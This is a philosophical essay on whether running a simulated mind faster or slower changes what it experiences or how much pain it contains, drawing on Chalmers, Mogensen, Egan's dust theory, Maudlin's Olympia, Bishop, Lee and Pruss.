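Chalmers would probably not be troubled by a mind that takes one step per century. To a similar objection, that an organised population could never be conscious, he replies that it seems just as unlikely that 100 billion neurons could be, yet they are. In one extension of his fading argument, tiny people replace the neurons one by one, then take over each other's tasks until a single person does all the work and keeps a written record of each component's state. Chalmers argues that if the causal organization survives, the experience does too. If that person spends one second on each of 100 billion neurons, updating the whole brain once takes about 3,200 years. Chalmers doesn't mention this, but his argument commits him to experience at a speed even slower than one step per century.

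At one step per century, the logic of the argument is the same, but the evidence for its main premise is weaker. People believe that rational minds know roughly what they are feeling because they have met many such minds, all of which can form a thought in about a second. A thought that takes 5,000 steps would last half a million years at one step per century, and it is much less clear that a mind this slow would have to be right about its own pain. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to a mind running at a thousand times normal speed.

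### Borderline headaches

Mogensen thinks an opponent of Chalmers can avoid both sudden loss and fading by treating the brains in the middle as borderline cases. Suppose a vivid experience of a basketball game just is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is brain activity. Halfway along, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other.

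Joe then doesn't mistake a faint experience for a vivid one. Nor can we truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience. Mogensen compares this to admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else.

This response needs a second assumption. If a technician began by replacing only the neurons that carry visual information, we would naturally expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache. He would then be badly wrong about what he sees. Mogensen avoids this by assuming holism, the view that the activity behind a sound or a pain is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. He notes that Chalmers accepts a form of holism too.

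Chalmers's best reply is to deny that consciousness has borderline cases, an intuition many philosophers share. Mogensen answers that life developed gradually from single cells to human beings, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe.

He also answers those who think every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the socks the sentence describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, an experienced scene might stay vivid until the activity carrying it is too degraded to carry anything.

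The borderline response doesn't need holism in the case of speed, because the operators speed up the whole mind together and never change vision alone. But it does need something to become vague as the speed rises. Adding silicon to a brain makes it less clearly a brain, but a computer with a higher clock rate is still clearly a computer. The opponent would need a theory on which a headache is a process that happens at roughly a certain pace, with no exact limits. That theory already includes the seconds premise, so the borderline response can defend the premise but gives nobody a reason to adopt it. The response also doesn't help a critic who thinks the fast headache is definitely milder, because the person who has it would still be wrong about how much it hurts.

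### People who are wrong about their own experience

Other critics accept that Joe is wrong about his experience but deny that this is so implausible. Mogensen cites the philosopher Ned Block in particular, and points to work by David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel for comparison. Chalmers says that Joe's reasoning and introspection aren't faulty, since his brain has the same functional organization as a healthy one. Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. He argues that if Joe reports a terrible headache but feels only a twinge, his introspection is plainly failing, whatever his functional organization.

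Healthy people may also make large mistakes of this sort. Some say they are always aware of a wide, detailed scene, including the feeling of their shoes, while others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Unless people's experiences differ enormously, one of these groups is badly wrong about its own experience. People also miss large changes in front of them, and may not notice when someone else replaces a stranger they were talking to.

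A defender of Chalmers can reply that people would notice these things if they knew where to attend, whereas Joe could never discover his mistake. But Joe can't discover it because Chalmers designed the case that way. Whatever has happened to Joe's experience, the parts of his brain that produce his judgements receive the same signals they would receive in a healthy brain, so they produce the same judgements. A person in a perfect virtual reality couldn't discover their mistake either, and nobody concludes from this that virtual reality is impossible.

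This objection applies fully to speed. Given the no-noticing claim, nobody should expect the person in a closed run to notice if speed altered the headache. Chalmers can still appeal to the general rule that rational people judge their experiences accurately, which he presents as an observation about the world, not a truth of logic. But observations of ordinary people provide little evidence about how well the rule holds at other speeds. Temperature slightly changes the speed of living brains, but the effect on experience could be too small for anyone to notice, so these changes are not good evidence about a thousandfold change. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, although he wouldn't be surprised if someone provided one, because something about Joe's situation is obviously bizarre.

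### A change that nobody experiences

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, agree that it would be very implausible for a person to experience dancing colours and report no change. They deny that anyone in Chalmers's example does experience dancing colours. The experience changes from red to blue when someone flips the switch, but it doesn't follow that anybody has an experience of its changing.

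Their first reason is that a person has to remember the red to notice that an apple has turned from red to blue. van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that the brain recalls a colour using some of the same mechanisms it uses to see one. After the switch, those mechanisms are in the silicon circuit. The person therefore sees a blue apple and remembers it as blue, so to them it never changed colour.

They then imagine replacing the whole brain at every flip of the switch and destroying the old one. The new silicon brain would be the same if there had never been a brain of neurons before it. They argue that it notices no change now, since it would notice none if it had existed all along. They conclude that nobody can repair Chalmers's argument, though they don't claim that its conclusion is false.

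The point about memory also applies to speed. During a fast throb, the person recalls the previous, slow throb while the program is running fast. If speed affects how pain feels, it may also affect how remembered pain feels, in which case the two throbs would seem alike. A defender can try to make memory unnecessary by switching speeds more often. If the operators change the speed every 1,000 steps, each throb contains ten alternating stretches, and any difference between them would be a flicker within a single throb. The person wouldn't need to recall an earlier throb to feel the flicker, but still wouldn't report it.

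The second argument is less useful against this rapid switching. It assumes that the brain's present state determines the experience, whatever came before. People who think that duration in seconds matters can't accept this, because they think an experience depends on a period of time, and a period that includes a switch differs physically from one that doesn't. They may have to accept that the person feels a flicker without ever forming a belief about it. Chalmers finds this kind of separation between feeling and judgement incredible.

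None of this affects the gradual argument, because it doesn't depend on memories of other runs. If the person in run 347 has a twinge and believes it is a terrible headache, they are wrong about a pain they are having now.

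## Testing the premise by what else it implies

A defender who relies on the gradual argument has to accept that a headache can last 600 million years, and critics can argue for stranger implications. If the headache depends on the states and not on how long each one lasts, perhaps it also doesn't matter whether a computer produces the states in order, in one place, or at all. Anyone sure that a shelf of saved files can't have a headache would then have a reason to reject the order-only premise.

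### A simulated man counts to ten

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character comes to accept most of these implications. Paul Durham makes a Copy, an upload of himself in a simulated flat, and experiments on it. At first, the Copy's brain simply runs seventeen times slower than the original, so Durham's voice reaches him as a squeak until software slows it down and lowers it by four octaves. Recorded music still moves him, although each note lasts seventeen times as long as it would outside. He reluctantly concludes that he would feel the same if people had worked out his states over thousands of years with an abacus.

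Durham's first experiment changes the simulation's time resolution rather than its speed. The software normally produces a complete description of the Copy's brain for every millisecond of simulated time. Durham lengthens this interval in stages while the Copy counts to ten, until the computer produces one full description at the start of the count and the next at the end. The Copy feels giddy but says he feels the same as always. He assumes that the control, a second Copy that Durham runs at the normal setting, has told the same lie. The two Copies end up identical after small discrepancies between them die away.

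In later experiments the computer computes the Copy's moments backwards, shuffled and scattered. He still experiences five moments as A, B, C, D, E when it produces them in the order D, B, C, E, A. He infers that cause and effect inside the computer may be irrelevant, and that his experience could assemble itself from unconnected events anywhere in the universe. This is the novel's "dust theory". *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes another Copy who cuts all contact with the outside world and then stops caring how fast he runs, even at "One instruction per millennium".

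### Which of these runs the proof covers

The proof of identical states covers the Copy's slow running, whatever the factor, but neither the longer intervals nor the shuffling.

With ten-second intervals, the control passes through 10,000 complete states during the count and the other Copy passes through one, so their state sequences differ. If the software solves the equations accurately, that one state matches the control's last, and both Copies end with the same memories and give the same report. But the match doesn't establish what the other Copy experienced during the count. He recognizes this himself when he presses a cut on his arm, feels it sting, and reflects that a later state containing a memory of the pain wouldn't account for the pain he has now.

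The proof doesn't cover a Copy whose moments are shuffled, because the state the computer produces next is no longer the one the rule gives for the state before it. Shuffling is also difficult in practice. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that a computer almost certainly couldn't reach the Copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. He suggests a workable version, in which the computer could first calculate all the intermediate states in some disguised form and only then produce them in the usual form, in any order.

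With that repair, a defender can easily answer that the disguised calculation ran in the right order, with each state leading to the next, so the Copy could have had his experience then. Producing the states again afterwards would be more like printing photographs of it. The Copy's report that nothing felt different is no evidence either way, since his initial state determined what he would say before the experiment began, and Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing.

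### Reading a headache off an odometer

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1996) argues for an even more extreme conclusion. He first claims that the relationships inside a simulation are the same whether a computer runs it slowly, quickly, intermittently or even backwards, and whether it represents numbers in binary or Roman numerals. Outsiders need some way of translating the computer's states to see what is happening in the simulated world, but its inhabitants don't.

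Moravec then allows every mathematically possible translation. These include an enormous lookup table that pairs each state of some process with a scene in the simulation. Such a table exists for any process, even the passage of time, so anything can count as a simulation of any possible world. He concludes that all possible worlds are as real to their inhabitants as this one is to us.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a related construction in 1988. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, explains it with a counting machine, such as a car's odometer. Suppose a program passes through the states q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3 while the odometer goes from 1 to 6. We can label readings 1 and 4 as q1, readings 2 and 5 as q2, and readings 3 and 6 as q3. Under those labels, the odometer has passed through the program's states in order. With six million readings and the right labels, it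 would also pass through the sequence of states for the headache.

On this view, any physical activity can count as a headache, given a suitable table for interpreting its states. But the connection to a headache comes entirely from the table. Whoever writes the table must already know the headache's whole sequence of states, and a different table would make the same odometer's activity count as a pleasant experience.

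### Requiring each state to cause the next

The best reply is that a physical system must do more than pass through the right states to carry out a computation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers argues that the system's causal structure has to match the structure of the computation. Each state must bring about the next, and if the system had been in a different state, it would have gone on to whatever state the program specifies for that one. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened counterfactuals.

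The toy machine with its own clock shows how to test for them. Its number x goes through 2, 0, 1, 4, 6, 5, 2, and a recording of the machine can display the same numbers. If someone changes x from 1 to 3 at step 2, the machine stays at 3 from then on, because 3 × 3 + 1 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The recording still continues to 4, 6, 5 and 2 after the same change.

Saved frames fail this test even when someone loads them in the right order, because the next frame will appear whatever the present one contains. Shuffled moments fail for the same reason. A system with scattered parts doesn't fail as long as the parts still affect one another, as processors in different buildings can, but it does fail once someone cuts the links. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, discusses a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff in which every neuron in a brain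 gets a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moment. Someone can then disconnect the neurons and move them to different parts of the universe, and they will still fire on schedule. But neuron B now fires whether or not neuron A does, so, as Maudlin points out, the neurons no longer carry out the same program.

Uniform changes of speed pass the test. The slow and fast computers apply the same rule to every possible state, including states that neither run enters. If the operators stop both runs at step 3,000,000, put an aspirin in the simulated cupboard, and start them again, the two altered runs will match step for step, by the same induction as before. A defender can therefore accept the thousandfold headache and reject the shuffled one without being inconsistent.

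Egan doesn't find this reply convincing. According to the dust theory, he writes, there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states. But the frames of a recording are correlated in the same way as the original states, and the recording still behaves differently from the original when someone changes a number. A supporter of the theory would have to say that this difference doesn't affect experience.

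Egan himself doesn't take the theory very seriously, for a different reason. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber observers in an orderly world by billions to one, yet the universe follows simple and uniform laws. A contributor to the forum discussion *getting over dust theory* ignores scattered minds because nobody can interact with them. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show that such minds feel nothing, since nobody can interact with a person in a closed run either.

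### A machine that does almost nothing

Maudlin's main argument challenges the second requirement, which concerns states that never occur. He argues against the view that a machine has a toothache whenever it runs the right program, and that nothing can be conscious unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation. A machine that ran a single cycle every thousand years, and lay in pieces for the other 999, would still be running its program. Maudlin finds the idea that such a machine would be conscious very odd, but he sees no way to turn the oddity into an objection.

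Maudlin adds a premise, which he calls the supervenience thesis, that a person's conscious state at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. Two systems that do exactly the same things over a period therefore have the same experiences, and an object that does nothing and affects nothing can't make a difference to those experiences. His reasons are that a pain exists only while someone feels it, and that stimulating part of a brain can produce a pain at that moment.

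Maudlin then designs two machines. The first, Klara, is a clockwork computer that runs the toothache program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty, which it fills or drains as the program requires. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. Where Klara returns to an earlier trough, he puts a second trough at the new position and joins the two with a pipe.

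A much simpler device can now make the same changes. An arm travels along the row from left to right, filling some troughs with a hose and hitting rods that open the drains of others. Its movements don't depend on how much water is in the troughs. If the troughs had started out differently, the arm would have done the same things and produced the wrong result, so it isn't running the program. Someone who thinks consciousness comes from computation will say that the arm has no toothache.

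Maudlin supplies the missing counterfactuals by attaching a float to each trough and chaining it to a separate copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy frozen in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water, its float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy takes over. A toothache of six million steps would need about six million copies. Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia. It responds correctly to every possible arrangement of water, so it is running the program. But during the toothache the water is always at the expected level, so none of the floats or copies moves.

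The premises now contradict one another. Olympia must have a toothache because it runs the program, and the arm cannot have one when it works alone. Yet everything that happens in Olympia during the toothache also happens when the arm works alone.

A computationalist might object that the two differ physically just because different counterfactuals are true of them. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes where a different push would have sent it.

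He also gives two versions in which the change is tiny. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen Klara. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam a released copy, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache has to stop. In the other, the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Olympia then has a toothache on one run and none on the next, although every moving part behaves as it did before.

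Some people accept this. Maloney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list message, says that computation depends on the entire physical structure, including parts that are inactive during a particular run. The position is consistent, but Maudlin shows what it implies for brains. Suppose the same neurons in a person's brain fire in the same pattern on two occasions, and between those occasions someone cuts a connection that played no part in either. On Maloney's view, the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

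*Conscious Computations*, a published reply, objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations a machine actually performs. If experience depends only on those computations, the machine's idle parts should make no difference to it. But then a defender can't explain why a recording has no headache by appealing to the responses a machine would have given to other inputs.

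### Taking the unused parts away

Maudlin adds parts that never operate, whereas Bishop imagines removing such parts from a conscious robot whose camera shows it a red square throughout. The robot's program branches at many points, and at each one someone deletes a branch that this input never triggers. The robot keeps reporting a red square as the branches are deleted, until its program is a single unbranching series of steps, no more complicated than the labelled odometer.

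Bishop's premise is that steps a machine never carries out cannot affect what it experiences. It implies that if the original robot sees red, so does the stripped-down one, and so does any physical system whose states are suitably labelled. He thinks this refutes functionalism, because functionalism would then make almost everything conscious.

Chalmers objected that the final robot doesn't respond to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by breaking the original robot's camera link, so that its image memory always contains a red square. This robot can't respond to its surroundings either, but its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so presumably it still sees red.

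The broken link shows that a mind can be conscious without being sensitive to the outside world. Defenders of the speed argument already accept that, because the person with the headache receives nothing from outside. But the broken link doesn't show that the deleted branches were unnecessary. If somebody wrote a green square into the image memory, the robot with the broken link would report green, while the stripped-down robot would still report red.

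Bishop models his series of robots on Chalmers's fading argument, but the argument has less force here. Chalmers's Joe keeps his functional organization at every stage, whereas Bishop's robot loses some of its own with every deletion. By the end, the robot says "red" because it can't say anything else, and it is much easier to believe that such a machine is wrong about its experience or has no beliefs about it.

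### What Maudlin's argument costs the causal reply

*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation requires few or no causal links, then what a system computes depends so much on who describes it that computation can't explain consciousness. A strongly causal notion of computation is more plausible, but it makes what a system computes depend partly on branches that never run.

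A defender of the causal reply can respond to Maudlin in two ways. One is to keep the requirement about unused states, reject the supervenience thesis, and accept that an idle piece of metal can prevent a toothache. The other is to require whatever makes the counterfactuals true to be active during the run. Maudlin recommends something like the second. He allows that consciousness may need a particular program structure, but says the system's physical activity has to support that structure directly. In an ordinary computer, the stored numbers help determine what happens at each step. In Olympia, the water levels don't influence the arm unless something goes wrong, so Olympia would not have a toothache even though it runs the program.

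The slow and fast headaches pass on either option, as long as durations don't count, because the same parts are active and the same parts idle in both runs. Maudlin's supervenience thesis doesn't show whether the headaches differ or are alike, because it applies only to systems that do the same things over the same period, and these runs take different amounts of time.

The second option is more attractive, but a defender who takes it can no longer rely on the argument from computation, because running the right program isn't enough to produce a headache. They have to say which features of the physical activity matter, and they need a reason to leave out its duration. Maudlin doesn't provide one. He leaves open the possibility that a brain made of pipes, with pulses of water in place of nerve signals, could be conscious. Such a brain would presumably run much more slowly than a living one,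 but he doesn't discuss whether a headache in it would feel the same.

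## Deciding whether the same experience is also the same amount of experience

If the order-only premise survives all these objections, the slow and fast headaches feel exactly alike. But by the operators' clock, the slow one lasts ten minutes and the fast one 0.6 seconds. If the operators had to run one of them and cared about the person inside, they would want to know whether the fast one contains less pain. Defenders of the same-amount claim say it doesn't. Mogensen tests their reasoning on an example that covers a whole life.

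### Simone's recorded life

When Simone is born, someone scatters microscopic probes throughout her nervous system, and they record her neural activity down to the molecules for the rest of her life. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate that activity several times, changing only the hardware's clock speed. Some runs finish in under an hour and others take decades. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that a mind's material doesn't matter, so each run creates a new person who has the experiences Simone had.

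He then asks how good these lives are in what he calls the phenomenal component of lifetime welfare, the part of a person's welfare that depends only on her experiences. This excludes any harm to Simone from a friend's dislike that she never found out about.

The inference he criticises starts from the fact that nobody in any of these lives can tell how fast the simulation is running, so the lives are subjectively indistinguishable. Subjectively indistinguishable experiences are equally good or bad for the people who have them, as far as feeling is concerned. So Simone's life goes equally well in every run. Since the runs differ enormously in clock time but not in how long they feel, felt duration must determine how much a pleasure or pain counts.

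The last sentence of that inference goes further than the same-amount claim requires. In the published paper, Mogensen grants that if every run is equally good, felt duration plausibly explains why. In an earlier version, he suggested that perhaps neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that long pains might be worse because of some deeper property that isn't essentially about time passing. He didn't name the property, but it could be the number of states a mind passes through. A defender of the same-amount claim could therefore stop appealing to felt duration and still hold that all the runs are equally good.

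Followers of Timothy Williamson would object that two indistinguishable experiences might differ in how much they hurt, because they think people are not always in a position to know even whether they are in pain. Mogensen sets this worry aside and grants that people can always know such things. He instead disputes that the lives are indistinguishable.

### Which moments to compare

As with functional isomorphs, the answer depends on which moments of the two lives we match. Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and the fastest run takes 50 minutes. Twenty minutes after the start, the Simone in that run is 32 years old, while the Simone in a run at ordinary speed is a newborn. If we match moments by the clock, we can easily tell these two apart, and therefore the two lives as well.

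If we instead match one Simone's 32nd birthday with the other's, the two moments in every pair are alike. Mogensen objects that each way of matching begs the question in favour of one kind of duration.

The defender can resist part of this charge. Matching a birthday in one run with the same birthday in the other is a sensible way to check whether the same things happen in both lives, and someone who thinks clock time matters could agree that the two birthdays feel alike. The disputed assumption enters with the next premise, that lives alike under this matching are equally good. Such a critic will say that the birthday party in the slow run contains more enjoyment because it lasts longer.

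The defender might avoid choosing a standard of time by accepting any one-to-one matching between the moments of two experiences. The experiences would then count as indistinguishable if, on at least one such matching, nobody could tell the paired moments apart. Simone's lives meet this condition, which doesn't refer to either kind of duration.

### A one-second pain and a two-second pain

Mogensen shows that this rule is too generous. He imagines a mind feeling a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feeling the same pain for two. The mind has no memory beyond a buffer of a few milliseconds. It comes into existence when the pain starts and vanishes abruptly when the pain ends, so it never has the chance to think that the pain has lasted more than a second.

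The function f(t) = 2t pairs each moment t of the short pain with a moment of the long one. For example, it pairs the moment a quarter of a second into the short pain with the moment half a second into the long one. The two moments in each pair feel the same, so by the defender's rule the two pains are indistinguishable. Yet the long pain seems worse, because it feels the same and lasts twice as long. If the rule is right, indistinguishable pains are not always equally bad.

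Mathematicians use the same function to show that there are as many points between 0 and 1 as between 0 and 2, although the second interval is twice as long. Pairing the moments of two pains likewise ignores how long each pain lasts, so it can show that they have the same character throughout without showing that they contain the same amount of pain.

The example only works because the pain is uniform. Suppose instead that the simulated person watches a simulated clock during a headache that lasts twenty minutes by that clock. No one-to-one matching of moments would make this headache indistinguishable from the ten-minute one, because fifteen minutes in, the clock would show a time that never appears during the shorter headache. The fast and slow runs of the ten-minute headache do match, but only if we pair the moments at which the simulated clock shows the same time.

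A defender could therefore limit the rule to experiences that contain a record of their own progress, such as a clock, a memory or a changing scene. The rule would then cover the two headaches but not the uniform pains. But it is hard to see why the record should matter so much. If a two-second pain is worse than a one-second pain because it lasts longer, putting a clock in the sufferer's view shouldn't make the pain's length irrelevant. The defender needs another explanation of why the longer uniform pain is worse.

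Mogensen thinks the view that clock time is the right measure is much more plausible than it first appears, but he gives no positive argument for it and doesn't offer the example as proof. On most accounts, the two uniform pains differ in felt duration as well as clock time, so people on both sides can agree that the longer one is worse.

### The same matching with the opposite conclusion

Lee had already used a matching of this kind in his 2013 draft on subjective duration. He compares five minutes of constant pain in an ordinary person with fifteen minutes of the same pain, pairing each moment t of the first with moment 3t of the second. He concludes that there is no intrinsic difference in experience between the two pains, and accepts this even though he calls it seemingly paradoxical. Mogensen instead concludes that matching pains can differ in how bad they are.

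He reaches it through what he calls the atomic view of experience. Suppose someone hears a high note followed by a low one. On the atomic view, this is a single experience that presents both notes and their order together, and it has no shorter experiences as parts. The philosopher Barry Dainton defends the rival view, that hearing the two notes is a process made up of an experience of the high note and then an experience of the low one. On the atomic view, a person's conscious life is a series of these atoms, which can take some time to occur and can overlap.

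Lee's main reason is based on how the brain detects the order of the two notes. The signal from the high note reaches the brain before the signal from the low note, and the brain has to compare them and produce a single representation of their order. He thinks the experience corresponds to that representation and not to the sequence of signals that led to it.

If the atomic view is right, how long a note seems to last is a feature of a single atom of experience, while a five-minute pain is a long series of atoms with no feel beyond theirs. Lee therefore rejects what he calls phenomenal duration, an intrinsic felt length that would belong to whole stretches of experience and measure how much experience a person had. He thinks clock time can't replace phenomenal duration, because it isn't part of how an experience feels. On his view, then, fifteen minutes of constant pain feels no different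 from five.

Lee also cites some evidence against a single inner measure of time. When one sound in a series differs from the rest, it seems to last longer than the others even if it doesn't. If this happened because the person's whole experience stretched, anything they saw at that moment should seem to stretch too. But according to a 2007 paper by Pariyadath and Eagleman, the odd sound does not make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. Lee recognises that a believer in phenomenal duration could reply that each sense has its own measure, though that would leave no single answer to how long a stretch of experience felt.

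Lee thinks the nearest thing to the felt length of a pain is how long it seems to have lasted when the person looks back on it. But he admits that this is a poor guide to how bad the pain was. Nobody facing an hour of pain would be much comforted to hear that somebody will later make it seem short. The impression may also depend on when the person looks back, and a very intense pain may leave no impression of its length.

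The atomic view implies that the fast and slow headaches have no intrinsic difference in feel, which a defender of the same-amount claim might welcome. But it doesn't explain why a constant pain is worse if it lasts three times as long, which the defender also believes. Lee sees the difficulty. Early in the draft, he considers a choice between two hour-long pains, one of which the person will have while their brain runs at twice its normal speed. He says common sense is to avoid that one, because it will be like two ordinary hours of pain. By the end, he denies that there is any intrinsic felt length to support this preference, and he suggests that people may have to revise it. He adds that this would be a problem for almost every ethical theory, since almost all give some weight to quantities of pleasure and pain.

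The weak point in Lee's argument is the step from "alike at every moment" to "no intrinsic difference". Two people whose headaches are exactly alike have more pain between them than either has alone. In the same way, a longer series of atoms could contain more pain without containing any new kind of atom. Lee's best answer is that anyone who says this must explain how to measure the extra pain, and that overlapping atoms are not easy to count.

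Mogensen resists in another way. He thinks the felt length of an interval could be the sum of how long each short part feels, so the person wouldn't need a single experience that takes in the whole interval. If the parts overlap, though, we would have to avoid counting the same moment twice.

### Matching by computational step

A defender can match two runs of a digital mind without relying on feelings or the laboratory clock by pairing the first step of one run with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose the mind with the uniform pain is a program that runs at 10,000 steps a second.

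| Run | Steps per second | Number of steps | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 s |
| Slower | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 s |
| Longer | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 s |

The function f(t) = 2t matches the original run with both the slower run and the longer one, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Matching the runs by step does, because every step of the slower run has a counterpart in the original, but the last 10,000 steps of the longer run have none. The defender can then say that the longer pain is worse because more happens in it, while in the slower run the same things happen at half the speed.

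Counting steps also helps with a problem that *The Subject in Subjective Time* raises in support of felt duration. The paper describes an arcade game that speeds up a player's brain, so that the player lives through decades in a few minutes. In another version, the player gets only a few minutes of play and false memories of those decades. The first game seems to matter far more to the player's welfare, but according to the paper, it is hard to explain why by looking at one moment at a time. People who measure the game by the clock can accept that every moment of the fast life occurred and still say that the player had only a few minutes of experience. Counting steps distinguishes the two games. At 10,000 steps per second of ordinary life, thirty years in the first game take about 9.5 trillion steps, while five minutes in the second take 3 million, plus however many are needed to install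 the memories.

The rule's drawback is that it again relies on a supervenience premise. A critic can agree that every step of the original run has a matching step in the slower one and that the two feel alike, but still think the slower run doubles the pain because each state lasts 0.2 milliseconds instead of 0.1. To rule that out, the defender must extend the order-only premise to cover the amount of experience as well as its character. The extended premise is stronger than the original, and it is so close to the same-amount claim that anyone who doubted the claim would need a further reason to accept the premise.

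Supervenience alone doesn't explain why the longer pain is worse, either. It implies that runs with the same states and dependences contain the same amount of experience, but it doesn't determine how runs with different states compare. The defender could add that twice as many steps of a given program contain twice as much pain. This is plausible only if the comparison stays within one program. The researchers who simulated a fly's brain cut the number of steps to a tenth by making each step cover more of the fly's time, and nobody would expect that change alone to reduce a pain by nine tenths.

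A brain has no steps to count, but a defender of the invariance argument can match two brains by their complete physical states. Even if the pain is uniform, neurons keep firing while the person feels it, so a slowed brain passes through the original states more slowly, while a brain that stays in pain for longer passes through new ones. The method would fail only for a mind that could be in pain while nothing in it changed. Slowing such a mind would make no physical difference, so a slower run could not be distinguished from a longer one.

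### Whether pleasure comes in pieces

In *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, the mathematician and philosopher Alexander Pruss (2016) turns the conflict between the two ways of matching into a contradiction. He describes three people who come into existence at one o'clock. Alice feels a constant pleasure for an hour and then dies. Bob's first hour is just like hers, and in his second hour he has the same experiences again. Chuck has the same stream of experience as Bob but runs twice as fast, so he lives for only one hour.

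Chuck's life is as pleasant as Bob's if people with the same inner stream have equally pleasant lives, however fast the stream runs. Chuck's life is also as pleasant as Alice's if people who live through the same period and feel the same pleasure at every moment have equally pleasant lives. Together, these principles imply that Bob's life is no more pleasant than Alice's. But having the same pleasant experience twice is surely better than having it once. Pruss keeps all three principles and concludes that continuous pleasure is impossible. On his view, any lasting pleasure or pain must consist of a finite number of pieces, which are either instantaneous or take some time but have no shorter parts.

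This resolves the contradiction if the pieces are instantaneous. Chuck then has twice as many pieces as Alice in the same hour, so he can't be feeling exactly what she feels at every moment. If the pieces take time and fill the hour without gaps, the solution is less clear, because Alice and Chuck seem to be feeling the same pleasure at any given moment. Pruss could answer that nobody feels an undivided piece at a single instant, and that the number of complete pieces is what counts.

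But counting pieces of pain is a problem for continuous minds, which Mogensen argues seem possible even if human minds turn out not to be continuous. A continuous mind would have no definite number of pieces of pain, or infinitely many, or exactly one for each unbroken period of consciousness. If it had exactly one, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second, provided the mind was unconscious before and after both. Pruss would deny that continuous pain is possible, but his main reason is the contradiction, and there are simpler ways to avoid it. Someone who matches lives by computational step will reject the principle that equates Alice with Chuck, while someone who thinks clock time matters will reject the one that equates Chuck with Bob.

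The simulated headache doesn't settle the matter in Pruss's favour, because the program runs in steps but the pain might not. A single throb takes 10,000 steps, and the person might feel it as one piece, as many pieces, or as something continuous that the steps only approximate.

### A slow processor spends most of its time waiting

One commenter in an online discussion of Simone's case argued that the runs were equal, without denying that clock time matters. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between changes of state but doesn't slow the signals inside it, apart from small side effects of temperature and voltage. The commenter compared this wait to a period of unconsciousness, whose length doesn't matter morally if nothing else changes.

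Suppose a circuit takes 1 nanosecond to settle into its next state after each clock tick. At 500 megahertz, the ticks come 2 nanoseconds apart, so the circuit changes for 1 nanosecond and is idle for 1. At 1 hertz, it still changes for 1 nanosecond, then is idle for the remaining 999,999,999. If experience occurs only while the circuit is changing, slowing the clock adds no experience, just as an hour under anaesthetic adds no pain to a headache that stops for that hour and then resumes.

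Suppose each step of the simulated person's program takes 50 ticks. The ten-minute headache then takes 300 million ticks, and at 1 nanosecond per tick the circuit spends 0.3 seconds changing.

| Settling time | Clock rate | Length of headache | Time changing | Time waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 500 megahertz | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 nanosecond | 500 kilohertz | 10 min | 0.3 s | 599.7 s |
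| 1 nanosecond | 1 hertz | 9.5 years | 0.3 s | 9.5 years |
| 1 microsecond | 500 kilohertz | 10 min | 300 s | 300 s |

In the first three rows, the operators use the same chip and change only its clock speed. By the commenter's reasoning, all three headaches contain 0.3 seconds of experience, although the longest lasts nine and a half years. Even a critic who measures pain in clock time could agree, by counting only the time when pain is present. Mogensen assumes that Simone's experiences take different amounts of clock time in different runs, but he notes that someone might reject this assumption if consciousness comes in short bursts with gaps between them.

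It is harder to say whether a waiting circuit is like an unconscious patient. Mogensen describes a 2020 study by Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of vertical lines, some shifted to one side. Two opposite shifts within 450 milliseconds of each other cancelled out in what people saw. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that visual experience updates at intervals, and Herzog and colleagues wrote as if there were gaps in consciousness between the updates. Mogensen thinks the evidence doesn't support such gaps. Consciousness might work like a liquid crystal display, which keeps showing one image until it changes to the next.

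If the simulated person's experience worked that way, the pain would continue during each wait, and a slower clock would prolong it. Defenders of the order-only premise hold that the program's states determine the experience, but the processor keeps the current state in memory throughout the wait. To say that the person feels nothing during the wait, they have to tie experience to the changes between states rather than to the states themselves.

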